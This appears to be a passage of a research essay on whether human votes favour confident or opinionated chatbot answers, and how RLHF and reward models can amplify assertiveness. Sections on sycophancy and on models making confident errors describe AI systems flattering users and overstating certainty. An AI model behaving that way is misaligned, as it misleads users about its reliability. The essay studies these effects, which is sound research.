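A test that doesn't record voters' positions measures only W. If W is 60%, voters on both sides may like opinionated answers equally, with a and b both at 60%. The same result is also possible if 75% of voters share the opinion, with a at 70% and b at 30%. If only 25% of the next audience shares the opinion, the same answer will still win 60% of the votes in the first case but only 40% in the second. A developer who took the original 60% as proof that users like opinions could be badly wrong about the next audience.

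The opposing preferences can also cancel out. If voters are evenly split, with a at 55% and b at 45%, then W is 50%, and nine million votes would show no overall preference. A researcher who knew the voters' positions would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a and b with about 390 decisive votes from each side, assuming the votes are independent.

Some prompts, such as "Why isn't affirmative action racist?", reveal the voter's position, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues relied on claims in the prompts for their analysis. But asking whether the United States should abolish the death penalty doesn't reveal a position, and neutral questions like this are where developers most want to know whether a chatbot should take a side.

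Researchers need to ask voters for their positions before showing them any answers, because the Michigan participants became surer of their choices after an AI agreed with them. Asking just beforehand might encourage people to vote for their own side, so it would be safer to ask days earlier, among questions on other subjects. The test also needs a balanced answer alongside the opinions, because otherwise researchers can't tell whether people were voting for the answer that agreed with them or against the one that disagreed.

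## Whether the effect survives when refusals, length and formatting are separated out

Hedged answers are often refusals, or shorter and less formatted than their rivals, so votes alone don't show what people disliked about them. Suppose voters don't mind hedging, so hedged answers that address the question win half their votes. If 20% of hedged answers are refusals, and refusals win only 15% of their votes, hedged answers as a group will win 43%. A researcher who didn't separate out the refusals would wrongly conclude that people dislike hedging.

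In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, the instruction to be cautious also produced many more refusals, which makes the effects of caution and refusal hard to separate. Arena's style control adjusts for length and formatting but does not measure hedging or refusal. Other researchers have tried to separate these features statistically, using existing votes and ratings.

### Finding out what differs between two answers

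*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to find features in seven collections of human choices, whereas most studies of this kind start with a list of features to measure. It leaves out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems.

First, they converted each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's to represent how the two differed. They then trained a small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct that difference from a set of 32 features, using only about four of them for a typical pair. Because so few features are used at a time, each one has to capture a difference that recurs in many pairs, such as one answer using emoji and the other not. A feature's value is positive if answer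 A has more of it, negative if B has more, and zero if it doesn't apply.

The network's features come without descriptions, so in the second step the researchers showed a language model five pairs with high values for a feature and asked it to describe the difference. Another model read 300 other pairs and judged which answer in each fitted the description better. The researchers kept a description only if these judgments matched the feature's values significantly better than chance.

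The third step estimates how each feature affects people's choices:

log-odds that A wins = α + β × (1 if A has more of the feature, 0 if B does) + γ × length difference

The researchers estimate α, β and γ from the votes. Then, holding the length difference constant, they calculate how much A's predicted win rate changes when A has more of the feature than B, rather than the reverse.

A change of −8 points means that A wins about 54% of the time when B has more of the feature and about 46% when A does, not that an answer drops from 50% to 42%. The last column of the table gives the approximate win rate of the answer with more of the feature, which is 50% plus half the change.

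| Source of the choices | What the answer did | Change in win rate (points) | Approximate win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Asserted definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 | 46% |
| PRISM | Declined to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 43% |
| HH-RLHF | Expressed uncertainty or deflected instead of answering directly | −14 | 43% |
| Arena | Refused the request | −31 | 34.5% |
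| Arena | Used cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 39.5% |
| Community Alignment | Said that the answer depends on the person and the circumstances | +1 | 50.5% |
| Reddit | Gave a definitive answer | +8 | 54% |

In predicting which answer people chose, the features achieved 93% of a trained reward model's advantage over guessing on Arena and 77% on PRISM. They achieved only 30% on HH-RLHF, where paid workers made the choices, so the analysis leaves out most of what those workers responded to.

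### Refusals and hedges in different places

Refusal has the largest effect in the table, but it is weak evidence about political neutrality. When Movva and colleagues read the Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, they found that one model had refused a toxic request and the other had often gone along with it. Many of the examples they print are requests for sexual or violent fiction. A visitor who wanted such a story had an obvious reason to vote against a model that refused to write it, whether or not they would want a chatbot's opinion on the death penalty.

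HH-RLHF shows the opposite preference on violent or illegal requests, where answers that complied did 14 points worse than answers that refused. So whether a refusal loses votes depends on the request and on who is voting.

The HH-RLHF result on uncertainty is also hard to interpret, because a single feature covers both expressing uncertainty and deflecting the question. Someone who asks which of two medicines to take might accept "probably the first one" but be annoyed by a question in return. The "cautious, noncommittal framing" on Arena has a similar problem, because it includes disclaimers and hypothetical wording. The estimate of its effect also doesn't hold refusals constant, so some of the 21 points may be the penalty for refusing, counted again.

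Community Alignment separates hedging from refusal better. A single model wrote all four answers to each prompt, with instructions to express different values, so the answers varied in content but were fairly consistent in style. Saying "it depends" made almost no difference to which answer people preferred. One participant preferred an answer saying that intermediate language skills are enough for most jobs but that senior roles may require more, and complained that another answer was "too strict". Here the hedge was part of a more accurate answer, and the reader could see what the answer depended on.

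Another of the seven collections, PKU-SafeRLHF, concentrates on risky requests. Answers that were definitive "instead of hedging or refusing" gained 9 points. When the comparison was between tentative and assertive wording, tentative answers led by 3 points. That difference is too small to read much into, and people may want extra caution on risky subjects, but the apparent penalty for hedging disappeared when the feature no longer included refusals.

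The Reddit figure comes from upvotes on comments written by people, so it isn't a blind test of chatbots. The researchers used only pairs in which the winning comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. Reddit readers can usually see who wrote a comment and how popular it already is. A definitive comment may also come from someone who knows the subject. The result is consistent with a preference for confidence, but weak evidence about what people want from a chatbot.

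### Why PRISM participants disliked both opinions and silence

In PRISM, people seem to have disliked it both when a chatbot gave an opinion and when it declined to give one. The two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Answers that asserted an opinion were compared with more neutral ones, while answers that declined were usually compared with ones that engaged with the question. Movva and colleagues conclude that participants wanted the model to respond, but with the right amount of balance.

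Several other PRISM results support this. Informative answers of several sentences did 44 points better than refusals and brief acknowledgments. Giving substantive information about abortion gained 11 points, and discussing religion neutrally gained 9. Answering only "yes", which is firm but explains nothing, lost 32 points. On this account, "I don't have personal opinions about the death penalty" would lose votes if the answer stopped there, and a firmly worded summary of the arguments should do better.

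A few results don't fit well. One feature, described as avoiding personal opinions in a neutral, informational tone, lost 8 points, while another with nearly the same description gained 5. Leaving out both sides' arguments made no difference. If that last result is right, participants liked a neutral tone and real information but didn't specifically reward answers for presenting two sides.

The contradiction may come from the one-line descriptions of the features. The researchers warn that these can't fully capture what a feature responds to, and the feature with the 8-point penalty may mostly have detected chatbots saying they have no opinions. The PRISM effects are also probably larger than they would be for typical pairs, because this analysis compares only the best-rated and worst-rated answers to each prompt.

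All these results are correlations, because nobody randomly assigned answers to be neutral or opinionated. Community Alignment shows how a correlation can mislead. Answers that emphasized environmental sustainability did 34 points worse, although about three-quarters of the participants described themselves as politically center or left. The examples suggest that people were rejecting advice they hadn't asked for, which is a simpler explanation than hostility to the environment. Someone who asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, for instance, got advice about renting clothes or buying them second-hand.

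A neutral answer could also lose for reasons unrelated to its neutrality. The PRISM answers came from 21 models, and if the weaker ones were more likely to say they had no opinions, part of the 14-point penalty would be for weak answers. Formatting is another possible cause, since the formula adjusts only for length. Answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text, gained 19 points on Arena, and answers written in prose instead of lists lost 48 in Community Alignment. Both effects are larger than the effect of asserting an opinion in PRISM.

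### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, removed more of these possible causes. They analyzed 29,347 ratings that 1,396 PRISM participants gave to the first answers in their conversations, on a scale from 1 to 100. Their formula is roughly

rating = conversation effect + model effect + position effect + β₁ × feature₁ + … + β₁₂ × feature₁₂

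The conversation effect limits the comparison to answers that the same person rated for the same prompt, so a generous rater or an easy question can't distort the result. The model effect removes any general advantage of one chatbot over another, and the position effect removes any advantage from an answer's place on the screen. The formula also includes length and formatting, along with features that the researchers measured by counting phrases.

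The table gives the change in rating when a feature rises by one standard deviation, a typical difference between answers to the same prompt.

| Feature | What the researchers counted | Change in rating (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Words | +5.56 |
| Lists and headings | Lines with list, heading or bold formatting | +1.93 |
| Several viewpoints | Phrases such as "some people argue", "both sides" and "depends on" | +0.65 |
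| Caution | Phrases such as "be careful", "risk" and "it is important to note" | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | Phrases such as "I cannot provide" and "as an AI" | −2.14 |

The penalty for refusal language remained after adjusting for length, formatting and the model that wrote the answer. It also remained in later turns, where participants chose between two answers from the same model, although it was only 0.81 points there. The 2.14-point penalty is small compared with the 52 points that typically separated the best and worst answers to a prompt, but it is the effect of only one standard deviation of refusal language. An outright refusal could be several standard deviations away from an ordinary answer, so its penalty could be larger.

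Caution phrases had practically no effect. This is good evidence that participants didn't mind safety warnings, but weaker evidence about hedging, because the list of caution phrases doesn't include "probably", "perhaps" or "I'm not sure". The list of viewpoint phrases includes "depends on" and wording typical of balanced answers. Those phrases were associated with slightly higher ratings at first but made no difference in later turns.

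The refusal list also includes phrases that aren't always refusals, such as "I do not have personal opinions", which a chatbot could write just before an excellent summary of both sides. The penalty may therefore partly reflect users' dislike of chatbots that talk about themselves, as well as their dislike of refusals. Some of the results from Movva and colleagues are consistent with this, since PRISM answers that didn't mention being an AI did 8 points better.

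On controversial topics, the penalty for refusal language was 1.18 points smaller than in conversations where participants could discuss anything. People may find it more reasonable for a chatbot to hold back on abortion than on a recipe. The reward for length was 1.68 points larger on controversial topics, perhaps because a longer answer can cover more of the arguments. Neither result shows that participants would have preferred an opinion.

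Participants also seem to differ a good deal in how they react to refusals. Chen and colleagues estimate that the effect of refusal language varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 3.43 points. If the individual effects follow a bell curve around the average of −2.14, roughly a quarter of participants would give higher ratings to answers with more refusal language. This is a rough estimate, because most participants had only about six conversations, but it suggests that a ranking based on averages would not reflect the preferences of a sizable group.

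PRISM collected these ratings in late 2023, and chatbots have changed a lot since then. A limit on length cut off nearly 13% of the answers mid-sentence. People may react differently to a modern chatbot that briefly declines to take a side and then explains the issue well.

### Asking another model which answer is more confident

None of the features so far is a direct measure of confidence. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, measured it by asking a language model to compare the two answers in each pair. For each of 40 traits, such as "makes more confident statements", the judge chose one answer, both or neither. The researchers then compared its choices with people's votes:

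strength = (2 × agreement − 1) × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge picked one answer as having more of a trait, and agreement is how often people preferred that answer. Strength is (2 × agreement − 1) × relevance. On Arena, the judge saw a difference in confidence in 43% of pairs, and people preferred the more confident answer in about 61.5% of those, so the strength is (2 × 0.615 − 1) × 0.43, or about 0.10. Strength ranges from −1 to 1, and a trait that rarely differs between answers will score close to zero even if people care about it a lot.

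To make traits easier to compare, the table converts the published results into win rates, meaning the share of votes won by the answer with more of each trait. It leaves out pairs in which the judge didn't choose either answer. MultiPref contains 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by two experts and two non-experts.

| The answer that… | Arena | PRISM | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes more confident statements | 62% | 61% | 65% |
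| acknowledges its limitations or uncertainty more | 41% | 48% | 53% |
| has a more avoidant tone | 17% | 41% | 49% |
| refuses to answer | 13% | 34% | 59% |
| is more factually correct | 68% | 76% | 76% |
| is more verbose | 58% | 64% | 68% |

Confident answers won in all three collections, and confidence had the most consistent effect of any trait. Reactions to refusals were much less consistent. A refusal won only 13% of the time on Arena but 59% in MultiPref, although the judge marked a difference in refusal in only about 5% of MultiPref pairs.

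Admitting uncertainty reduced an answer's votes on Arena but made little difference in the other two collections. In the experiments on reliance, hedging put people off much more than claims of certainty attracted them, so if people were voting on tone alone, answers that admit uncertainty should have lost votes in all three collections.

The confident answers may have won partly for other reasons. The researchers didn't adjust for length, and longer answers also won. The judge tended to rate the same answers as both confident and correct, and correct answers won even more often than confident ones, so this overlap could account for much of the 61% to 65%. Formatting probably matters less in PRISM, where the judge found a difference in the use of bold and italics in only 2% of pairs, compared with 60% on Arena.

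Confidence is also hard to measure. Two members of the research team labeled 101 pairs themselves. Where both saw a difference in confidence, they agreed only 67% of the time on which answer was more confident, compared with 89% for verbosity. Ratings from AI judges can differ even more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated GPT-5.1 Chat slightly less confident than GPT-4o, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rated it much more confident.

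Random labeling errors would usually make the effect of confidence look smaller than it is, but a judge that wrongly labels good answers as confident would make it look larger. The results from Findeis and colleagues support a link between confidence and votes, but they can't show how much of that link would remain if the answers were equally long and equally correct.

### A result that suggests refusals hardly matter

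Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, classified about 72% to 73% of both winning and losing answers in HH-RLHF as refusals, and concluded that refusing isn't a strong factor in people's preferences. Giving a reward model information about whether each answer was a refusal raised its accuracy in predicting human choices only from 72% to 74%. Information about toxicity raised it to 78%.

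A refusal rate of nearly three-quarters is implausibly high. The detector probably counted many answers that only apologized, expressed doubt or asked a question. It may also have read the whole conversation instead of just the final answer. The two versions in each HH-RLHF entry differ only in that answer, so the shared text would then make the two rates nearly equal whatever people preferred.

Even a perfect detector could find refusals at equal rates among winners and losers, because people react to refusals differently depending on the request. If the refusal won 70 of 100 pairs about dangerous requests and 30 of 100 pairs about ordinary ones, refusals would make up half of the winners and half of the losers, even though people cared about them in both situations. Results from Movva and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in HH-RLHF, where people disliked both deflection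 and answers that went along with violent or illegal requests. Oprea and Bâra's finding is therefore not a good reason to ignore refusals when studying neutrality.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

Adjusting old votes can't fully solve these problems, because some combinations of features may rarely occur in them. If almost every uncertain answer in a collection is also evasive, no formula can reliably separate the votes lost to uncertainty from those lost to evasiveness. Chen and colleagues recommend a controlled experiment that varies the qualities of an answer independently. Such an experiment on confidence and side-taking could work as follows.

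The answers to the death penalty question would differ only in their last sentence. They would all open with "Courts sometimes convict innocent people, and nobody can reverse an execution. But some murders are so cruel that many people think only death is a just punishment."

| Side | Firm ending | Hedged ending |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish | The right course is to abolish the death penalty. | It might be better to abolish the death penalty. |
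| Keep | The right course is to keep the death penalty. | It might be better to keep the death penalty. |
| Balanced | Americans disagree about which of these concerns matters more. | The answer may depend on which concern matters more. |

All six endings are nine words long, and none of the answers is a refusal or has any formatting. The opinionated answers also include the other side's argument, so a vote against one can't be a complaint about an omission. The one-sided answers that Stray and colleagues tested did leave out the other side, which makes it hard to separate dislike of the verdict from dislike of the omission. The order of the two opening arguments should vary at random so that neither side always comes second.

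Before the vote, a separate group should rate how sure each answer sounds and which side it takes. Changing one sentence may be too subtle, so the researchers may need to hedge more of the answer, but they should hedge only claims that are open to doubt. "Perhaps nobody can reverse an execution" would sound foolish, and voters would penalize the answer for that.

The voters would have stated their own views some days earlier, in a survey on several subjects. Each would then see two of the six answers in random order, with a button for a tie. Votes between firm and hedged versions of the same answer measure the effect of confidence. Votes between a balanced answer and an opinion in the same tone measure the effect of taking a side. The researchers could then analyze all the votes together:

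log-odds that A wins = c × F + n × N + g × G + m × (F × G)

For each answer, F is 1 if it is firm and 0 if it is hedged. N is 1 if it is balanced and 0 otherwise. G is 1 if it takes the voter's side, −1 if it takes the opposite side and 0 if it is balanced. The formula uses the difference between A's value and B's for each term, including the product F × G. Voters with no view would need a separate analysis.

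A positive c means that people reward confidence, a positive n neutrality, and a positive g agreement. All three can be true at once. For example, if c is 0.2, n is 0.3, g is 0.5 and m is 0, the firm version of an answer would beat the hedged version 55% of the time. A balanced answer would win 45% of votes against an opinion that the voter shares and 69% against one that the voter opposes. If voters were evenly divided, it would win 57% overall, and that average would not show that voters prefer an opinion they share to a balanced answer.

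The last term, m, shows whether confidence helps only when the voter agrees with the answer. The formula used by Sharma and colleagues had no such term. If c and m are both 0.2, a firm ending would beat a hedged one 60% of the time when the answer takes the voter's side and 50% of the time when it takes the other side.

Questions of fact need separate results because their answers can be wrong. One such question is whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and research hasn't found that it does. The six answers could say yes, no or that the matter is open, again with a firm and a hedged version of each. The most important comparison is between the firm "yes" and the hedged "no". If the firm "yes" wins among people who didn't already know the answer, a confident tone is leading voters to choose a false answer over a true one. Leaving this question open would be false balance, so votes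 against those answers shouldn't count as votes against neutrality.

The experiment should also include factual questions that researchers haven't settled, such as whether executions deter murder, because hedging is the accurate choice on these. A chatbot that hedges only where the evidence is uncertain might lose votes only on the unsettled questions, and an average over all the questions would hide that.

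By the earlier sample-size calculation, detecting a 55% win rate for firm answers takes about 780 decisive votes, or roughly 1,500 if each person casts ten. The researchers would need that many for each kind of question, and more to test whether the effect depends on agreement. They should spread the votes over many issues, because people may react unusually to any one issue, such as the death penalty. They could also add a plain refusal as a seventh answer and report its results separately to show how much a chatbot loses by not answering.

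## Whether training on votes makes models more assertive

A preference so small that it takes hundreds of votes to detect can still change a chatbot a great deal. RLHF trains a chatbot to write whatever scores best, not to match the proportions of the votes. If confident answers score slightly higher, the chatbot may end up writing them most of the time.

### How a small preference can grow

RLHF has two aims that pull against each other. The chatbot should write answers that the reward model scores highly, but it should also stay close to the model it was before this stage of training. Otherwise it might drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers balance the two aims with a number called β (beta), the strength of the pull toward the original model. Training tries to maximize

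average reward − β × distance from the original model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The chatbot that does best by this rule follows an exact formula:

new probability of an answer = original probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers to the prompt add up to 1. When β is large, exp(reward / β) is close to 1 for every answer, so the probabilities change little. When β is small, the formula magnifies small differences in reward.

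Suppose assertive answers win 54% of votes against hedged answers with the same content. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between them is the log of the odds, ln(0.54/0.46), or about 0.16. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of an assertive answer by exp(0.16/0.1), or about 5. A model that originally wrote equal numbers of assertive and hedged answers would then write assertive ones about 83% of the time.

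| β | Assertive share if it was 50% before training | Assertive share if it was 10% before training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 36% |
| 0.05 | 96% | 73% |

If the model started from an even mix, a β of 1 would reproduce the voters' 54%, and any smaller value would push the share higher. The result depends only on the ratio of the reward gap to β, so a β of 0.1 can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the rewards.

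By the same arithmetic, training on votes would make a model more neutral wherever neutral answers win more often. In PRISM, more neutral answers won about 54% of the time against answers that asserted opinions. With a β of 0.1, training would turn an even mix of the two into one that is about 83% neutral.

Training on votes can also turn a majority's opinion into a chatbot's usual answer. In the hypothetical group split 60 to 40 in favor of keeping the death penalty, the majority's answer scored 47 points above the balanced one, which scored 47 points above the minority's. Each 47-point difference is a reward gap of about 0.27. If the original model gave each of the three answers a third of the time, training with a β of 0.1 would make it argue for keeping the death penalty about 93% of the time.

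Training data also tends to lose information about how strong a preference was. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an early Anthropic project in which people compared answers on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. The company reduced each rating to a win or loss before training the reward model, so a rater who slightly preferred the firmer wording had as much influence as one who found one of the answers useless.

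### When the calculation goes wrong

The 83% figure assumes that the reward model learned the gap of 0.16 accurately, and that it gives all assertive answers the same reward and all hedged answers the same slightly lower one. It also assumes that training reaches the best possible chatbot, but in practice developers stop earlier.

That last assumption can reverse the result. For example, half the hedged answers might usefully explain what is uncertain and score 0.4 above the average hedged answer, while the other half are vague and score 0.4 below it. Assertive answers would still win about 54% of votes against hedged ones. But after training with a β of 0.1, about 85% of the chatbot's answers would be hedged, and nearly all of those would be the useful kind. This happens because the chatbot learns to write the best-scoring answers, and a category's average score matters much less.

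*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that training makes a trait more common if it is over-represented among the original model's high-reward answers, and that stronger training makes the effect larger. The paper is about sycophancy, but the mathematics applies equally to confidence, hedging or neutrality. It also shows that the change depends on how common the trait was to begin with, as in the table above. If a model hardly ever writes a certain kind of answer, training has few examples to reinforce.

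The paper applies the same analysis to best-of-N selection, in which a model drafts N answers and a reward model picks one. Suppose the model drafts four answers, each equally likely to be assertive or hedged, and the assertive ones always score slightly higher. The reward model will pick an assertive answer unless all four drafts are hedged, which happens one time in 16, so users would see assertive answers 94% of the time, however small the difference in scores.

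### What reward models penalize

Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, for this bias. They had it score reply openings like those in their experiment on reliance, without the answers. Plain openings such as "The answer is" scored 4.03 on average, openings that expressed certainty scored 0.82, and hedged openings scored −1.86. If these scores worked like Bradley–Terry scores, a plain opening would beat a hedged one more than 99% of the time.

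The choices in the reward model's training data were far less lopsided. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% versus 2.72%. The reward model may have exaggerated a weak preference against hedging in that data, but its scores may also have been unreliable because it was scoring fragments instead of complete answers.

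*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by using complete answers. It tested the same OpenAssistant model and four newer ones, including the leader on a standard ranking of reward models. The questions came from tests of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. Each answer came in two versions, one beginning "The answer is" and the other "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

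All five reward models tended to score a direct wrong answer above the same wrong answer with a hedge. They also became worse at picking the right answer when it was hedged and the wrong one wasn't, with accuracy falling by 22.6% on average. This is good evidence that recent reward models still have the bias. The experiment used a first-person hedge, though, and Kim and colleagues found that people react worse to first-person hedges than to impersonal ones. An impersonal hedge such as "The evidence is mixed" might lower an answer's score less.

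Several of the newer reward models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one, after their developers had selected training data to stop them from favoring long answers. Developers can evidently reverse a bias they set out to remove, but these models were still biased against hedging.

Fein and colleagues didn't use these reward models to train chatbots. A reward model that penalizes hedging creates pressure toward confident answers, but the effect on a chatbot also depends on β, the original model and the rest of the training.

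### Models before and after training

The best way to measure that effect is to compare the same model before and after preference training. Zhou and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-3 base model, trained only to continue text, with a version that had supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and a version that had RLHF. They asked each to answer questions and say how certain it was. The first two used more hedges than expressions of certainty, and the RLHF version did the reverse. Meta's Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base model and its chat version, although that comparison can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of supervised fine-tuning.

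Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. They tested a version of Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF, and Tulu 2 7B before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Both models' confidence ratings were fairly spread out before preference training and mostly high afterwards.

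Leng and colleagues also found a likely cause. They made two copies of each answer and added a high confidence score to one and a low score to the other. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, even when people had rejected the answer.

Higher confidence doesn't always mean worse calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Leng and colleagues say that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but their results for Llama 3 8B are mixed. The average gap between that model's stated confidence and its accuracy was smaller after RLHF in nine of 12 tests.

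The results on a set of school mathematics problems suggest why. When the model reasoned step by step, its accuracy rose from 55% to 74% after RLHF, and its calibration error fell from 44 to 26 percentage points. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. That sum rose from about 98.5% to 99.6%, a much smaller increase than the rise in accuracy.

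Hosking and colleagues compared two different models rather than two versions of the same model. Differences in training may explain why Llama 2 13B sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality. Cohere fine-tuned Command on preference scores, while Meta trained Llama with reinforcement learning on answers that Llama wrote. Hosking and colleagues suggest that this method may have raised Llama's assertiveness even more than its quality.

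The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and it is weak because both models had learned from people's preferences and also differed in size, training data and developer. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere. Llama's ordinary answer to the question about sloe gin wasn't especially assertive, since it warned that making the drink at home might be illegal.

Preference training also seems to increase agreement with users. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested four open model families with published versions from different stages of training. In every family, the finished model agreed with a user's stated view more than the base model did. The sharpest rise was in OLMo 3.1 32B, where DPO increased the effect of the user's view from 19 to 42 points. Some recent commercial models were swayed less by users' views, so the increase isn't inevitable.

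These comparisons support the idea that preference training can make chatbots sound more certain, but none of them measured how often a model took a side on a contested question. A chatbot that drops "I think" from its answers about capital cities may still decline to give an opinion on the death penalty.

### Confidence that users can't see

Much of the newer research measures the probability that a model assigns to its own words. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, put 22,267 trivia questions to five base models and their chatbot versions. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the model assigned its words, or pieces of words, an average probability of at least 95%. The chatbot versions made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base models. For Mistral 7B, the number rose from 97 to 1,366, or about 6% of all questions.

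Part of the increase in confident errors came from the format of the prompt. Chatbots usually receive questions with special markers that show whose turn it is, and base models don't. In a separate test of three models, Huang and colleagues gave the chatbots the same plain prompts as the base models. About half of the increase remained for Mistral 7B, about a third for Qwen3 8B, and only about 15% for Llama 3 8B. The chatbots were still more overconfident than the base models, but these counts don't support the researchers' conclusion that changes to the models themselves explain most of the increase.

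These probabilities also don't measure how assertive a chatbot sounds. A chatbot can assign a probability of 99% to the words "I'm not sure". Reinforcement learning can narrow a model's choice of words even when there is no fact to be sure about. In an example from *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), a model had to describe two children playing with a ball on a beach. After training, it concentrated its probability on fewer opening words, as the formula for RLHF predicts whenever some phrasings score better than others.

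The training method seems to matter as well as the data. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3 4B on identical data in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO pushed the model's probabilities toward the extremes. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changed where confidence was informative in models that reason before answering. After training, confidence early in the reasoning was a poor guide to whether the answer would be right, but confidence over the whole chain of reasoning separated right from wrong answers well.

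### Labels from AI judges

Many developers no longer rely only on people to choose between answers. Human preference data is expensive and slow to collect, and according to Lambert many new teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. The mix of human and AI labels behind the latest models isn't public. If AI judges choose different answers than people do, the same training method could have a different effect on a chatbot.

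There is some evidence that preference ratings can favor hedging. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) examined a dataset in which GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, had rated answers to questions about images. They kept only pairs of answers whose word counts differed by at most 15%. The preferred answers contained 2,664 hedges, such as "appears to be" and "possibly", and the rejected ones contained 1,794, a ratio of 1.48.

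They then used pairs labeled by GPT-4V to train LLaVA 1.5 7B, an open model that answers questions about images, with DPO. Its answers on three tests contained 2.3 times as many hedges as before. On one of the tests, the share of answers with at least one hedge rose from 11% to 55%. These counts don't adjust for answer length, so longer answers may explain part of the increase, but probably not all of it.

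AI judges may have a good reason to favor hedges in descriptions of images. If the picture shows a cat, a model that says "there appears to be a dog" makes a smaller mistake than one that says "there is a dog". Some of the phrases, such as "suggesting that they are friends", express an inference more than a doubt, so the judge may have rewarded answers that interpreted the picture.

Liang and colleagues tried to rule out differences in content by rewriting 96 answers without changing their claims about the image. Scores from three newer AI judges rose by about 8%. However, the rewrites added hedges, a formal opening and a sentence of filler, so the experiment can't show which change the judges rewarded.

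The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested are also AI systems, and they gave lower scores to hedges in answers to factual questions. The results therefore don't show that people dislike hedging while AI judges favor it, especially since the studies differed in wording, task and judge. But the preference-training study does show that a chatbot learns to hedge when the preferred answers contain more hedges, so such training has no built-in tendency toward confident language.

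The source of the labels matters on contested questions too. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected questions on which people disagree, including moral dilemmas and political controversies. Five models were fairly neutral when they answered these questions with a neutral option available. When the same models judged two opposing answers, they were much more likely to favor one side, even though they could declare a tie. A company that used such a judge to label training data could teach a chatbot to take sides, even if the judge would have given a neutral answer itself.

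The judges may have been rewarding the better-argued answer rather than the position they favored, since the researchers found that reasoning and presentation influenced the verdicts. The study is evidence that AI judges favor one opinion over another, but it doesn't show whether they prefer opinionated answers to balanced ones, because they had no balanced answer to choose.

When people provide the labels, it matters whether the person choosing between answers also wrote the prompt. Lambert credits John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with asking whether companies should have different people write the prompts and choose the answers, to avoid sycophancy. Someone who judges a stranger's conversation has less reason to reward an answer for agreeing with the stranger. But separating the jobs makes long conversations harder to collect, because somebody has to choose a reply before the conversation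 can continue.

### Changing the training

Developers can correct a bias by changing the labels, the reward model or the training process. Liang and colleagues changed the labels, replacing GPT-4V's ratings with a score for how well the image supported each answer, based on the model's internal activity. Preferred and rejected answers then contained almost the same number of hedges, with a ratio of 1.02.

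The new labels also made the trained model more accurate. Before this training, 53% of LLaVA's answers on one test mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture. The figure fell to 44% after training on GPT-4V's labels and to 19% after training on the new ones. But on another test, the model trained on the new labels mentioned less of what was in the picture, so it may have avoided some mistakes by saying less. The method also needs something to check answers against, such as an image, and questions about values have no equivalent.

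Leng and colleagues corrected the reward model. In their first method, they added high and low confidence scores to pairs of answers and gave the reward model further training, so that it would favor high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. Their second method left the reward model alone and changed how training used its scores:

new reward = reward + 2 × (reward − recent average) × (confidence − 0.5)

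Here, confidence runs from 0 to 1, and the reward model scores the answer alone, without the confidence rating. If an answer scores 0.5 above the recent average and the chatbot rates its confidence at 0.9, the chatbot gets a bonus of 0.4. If the answer scores 0.5 below the average, the same confidence lowers its reward by 0.4. High confidence therefore raises the reward only when the answer scores above the recent average.

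The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on a multiple-choice test of common sense. The last column is the chance that the model gave a right answer a higher confidence rating than a wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 50% would mean that the ratings were useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Right answer rated surer than wrong one |
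|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 71.8% | 20.8 | 59% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 76.4% | 17.3 | 58% |
| Corrected reward model | 77.1% | 12.1 | 56% |
| Corrected reward formula | 77.0% | 4.6 | 58% |

The corrected formula removed most of the calibration error without reducing accuracy. But the last column hardly changed: the chatbot stated lower confidence overall, but its confidence was hardly any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Users would get a more accurate idea of how often the chatbot is right, but still little help in deciding which answers to check.

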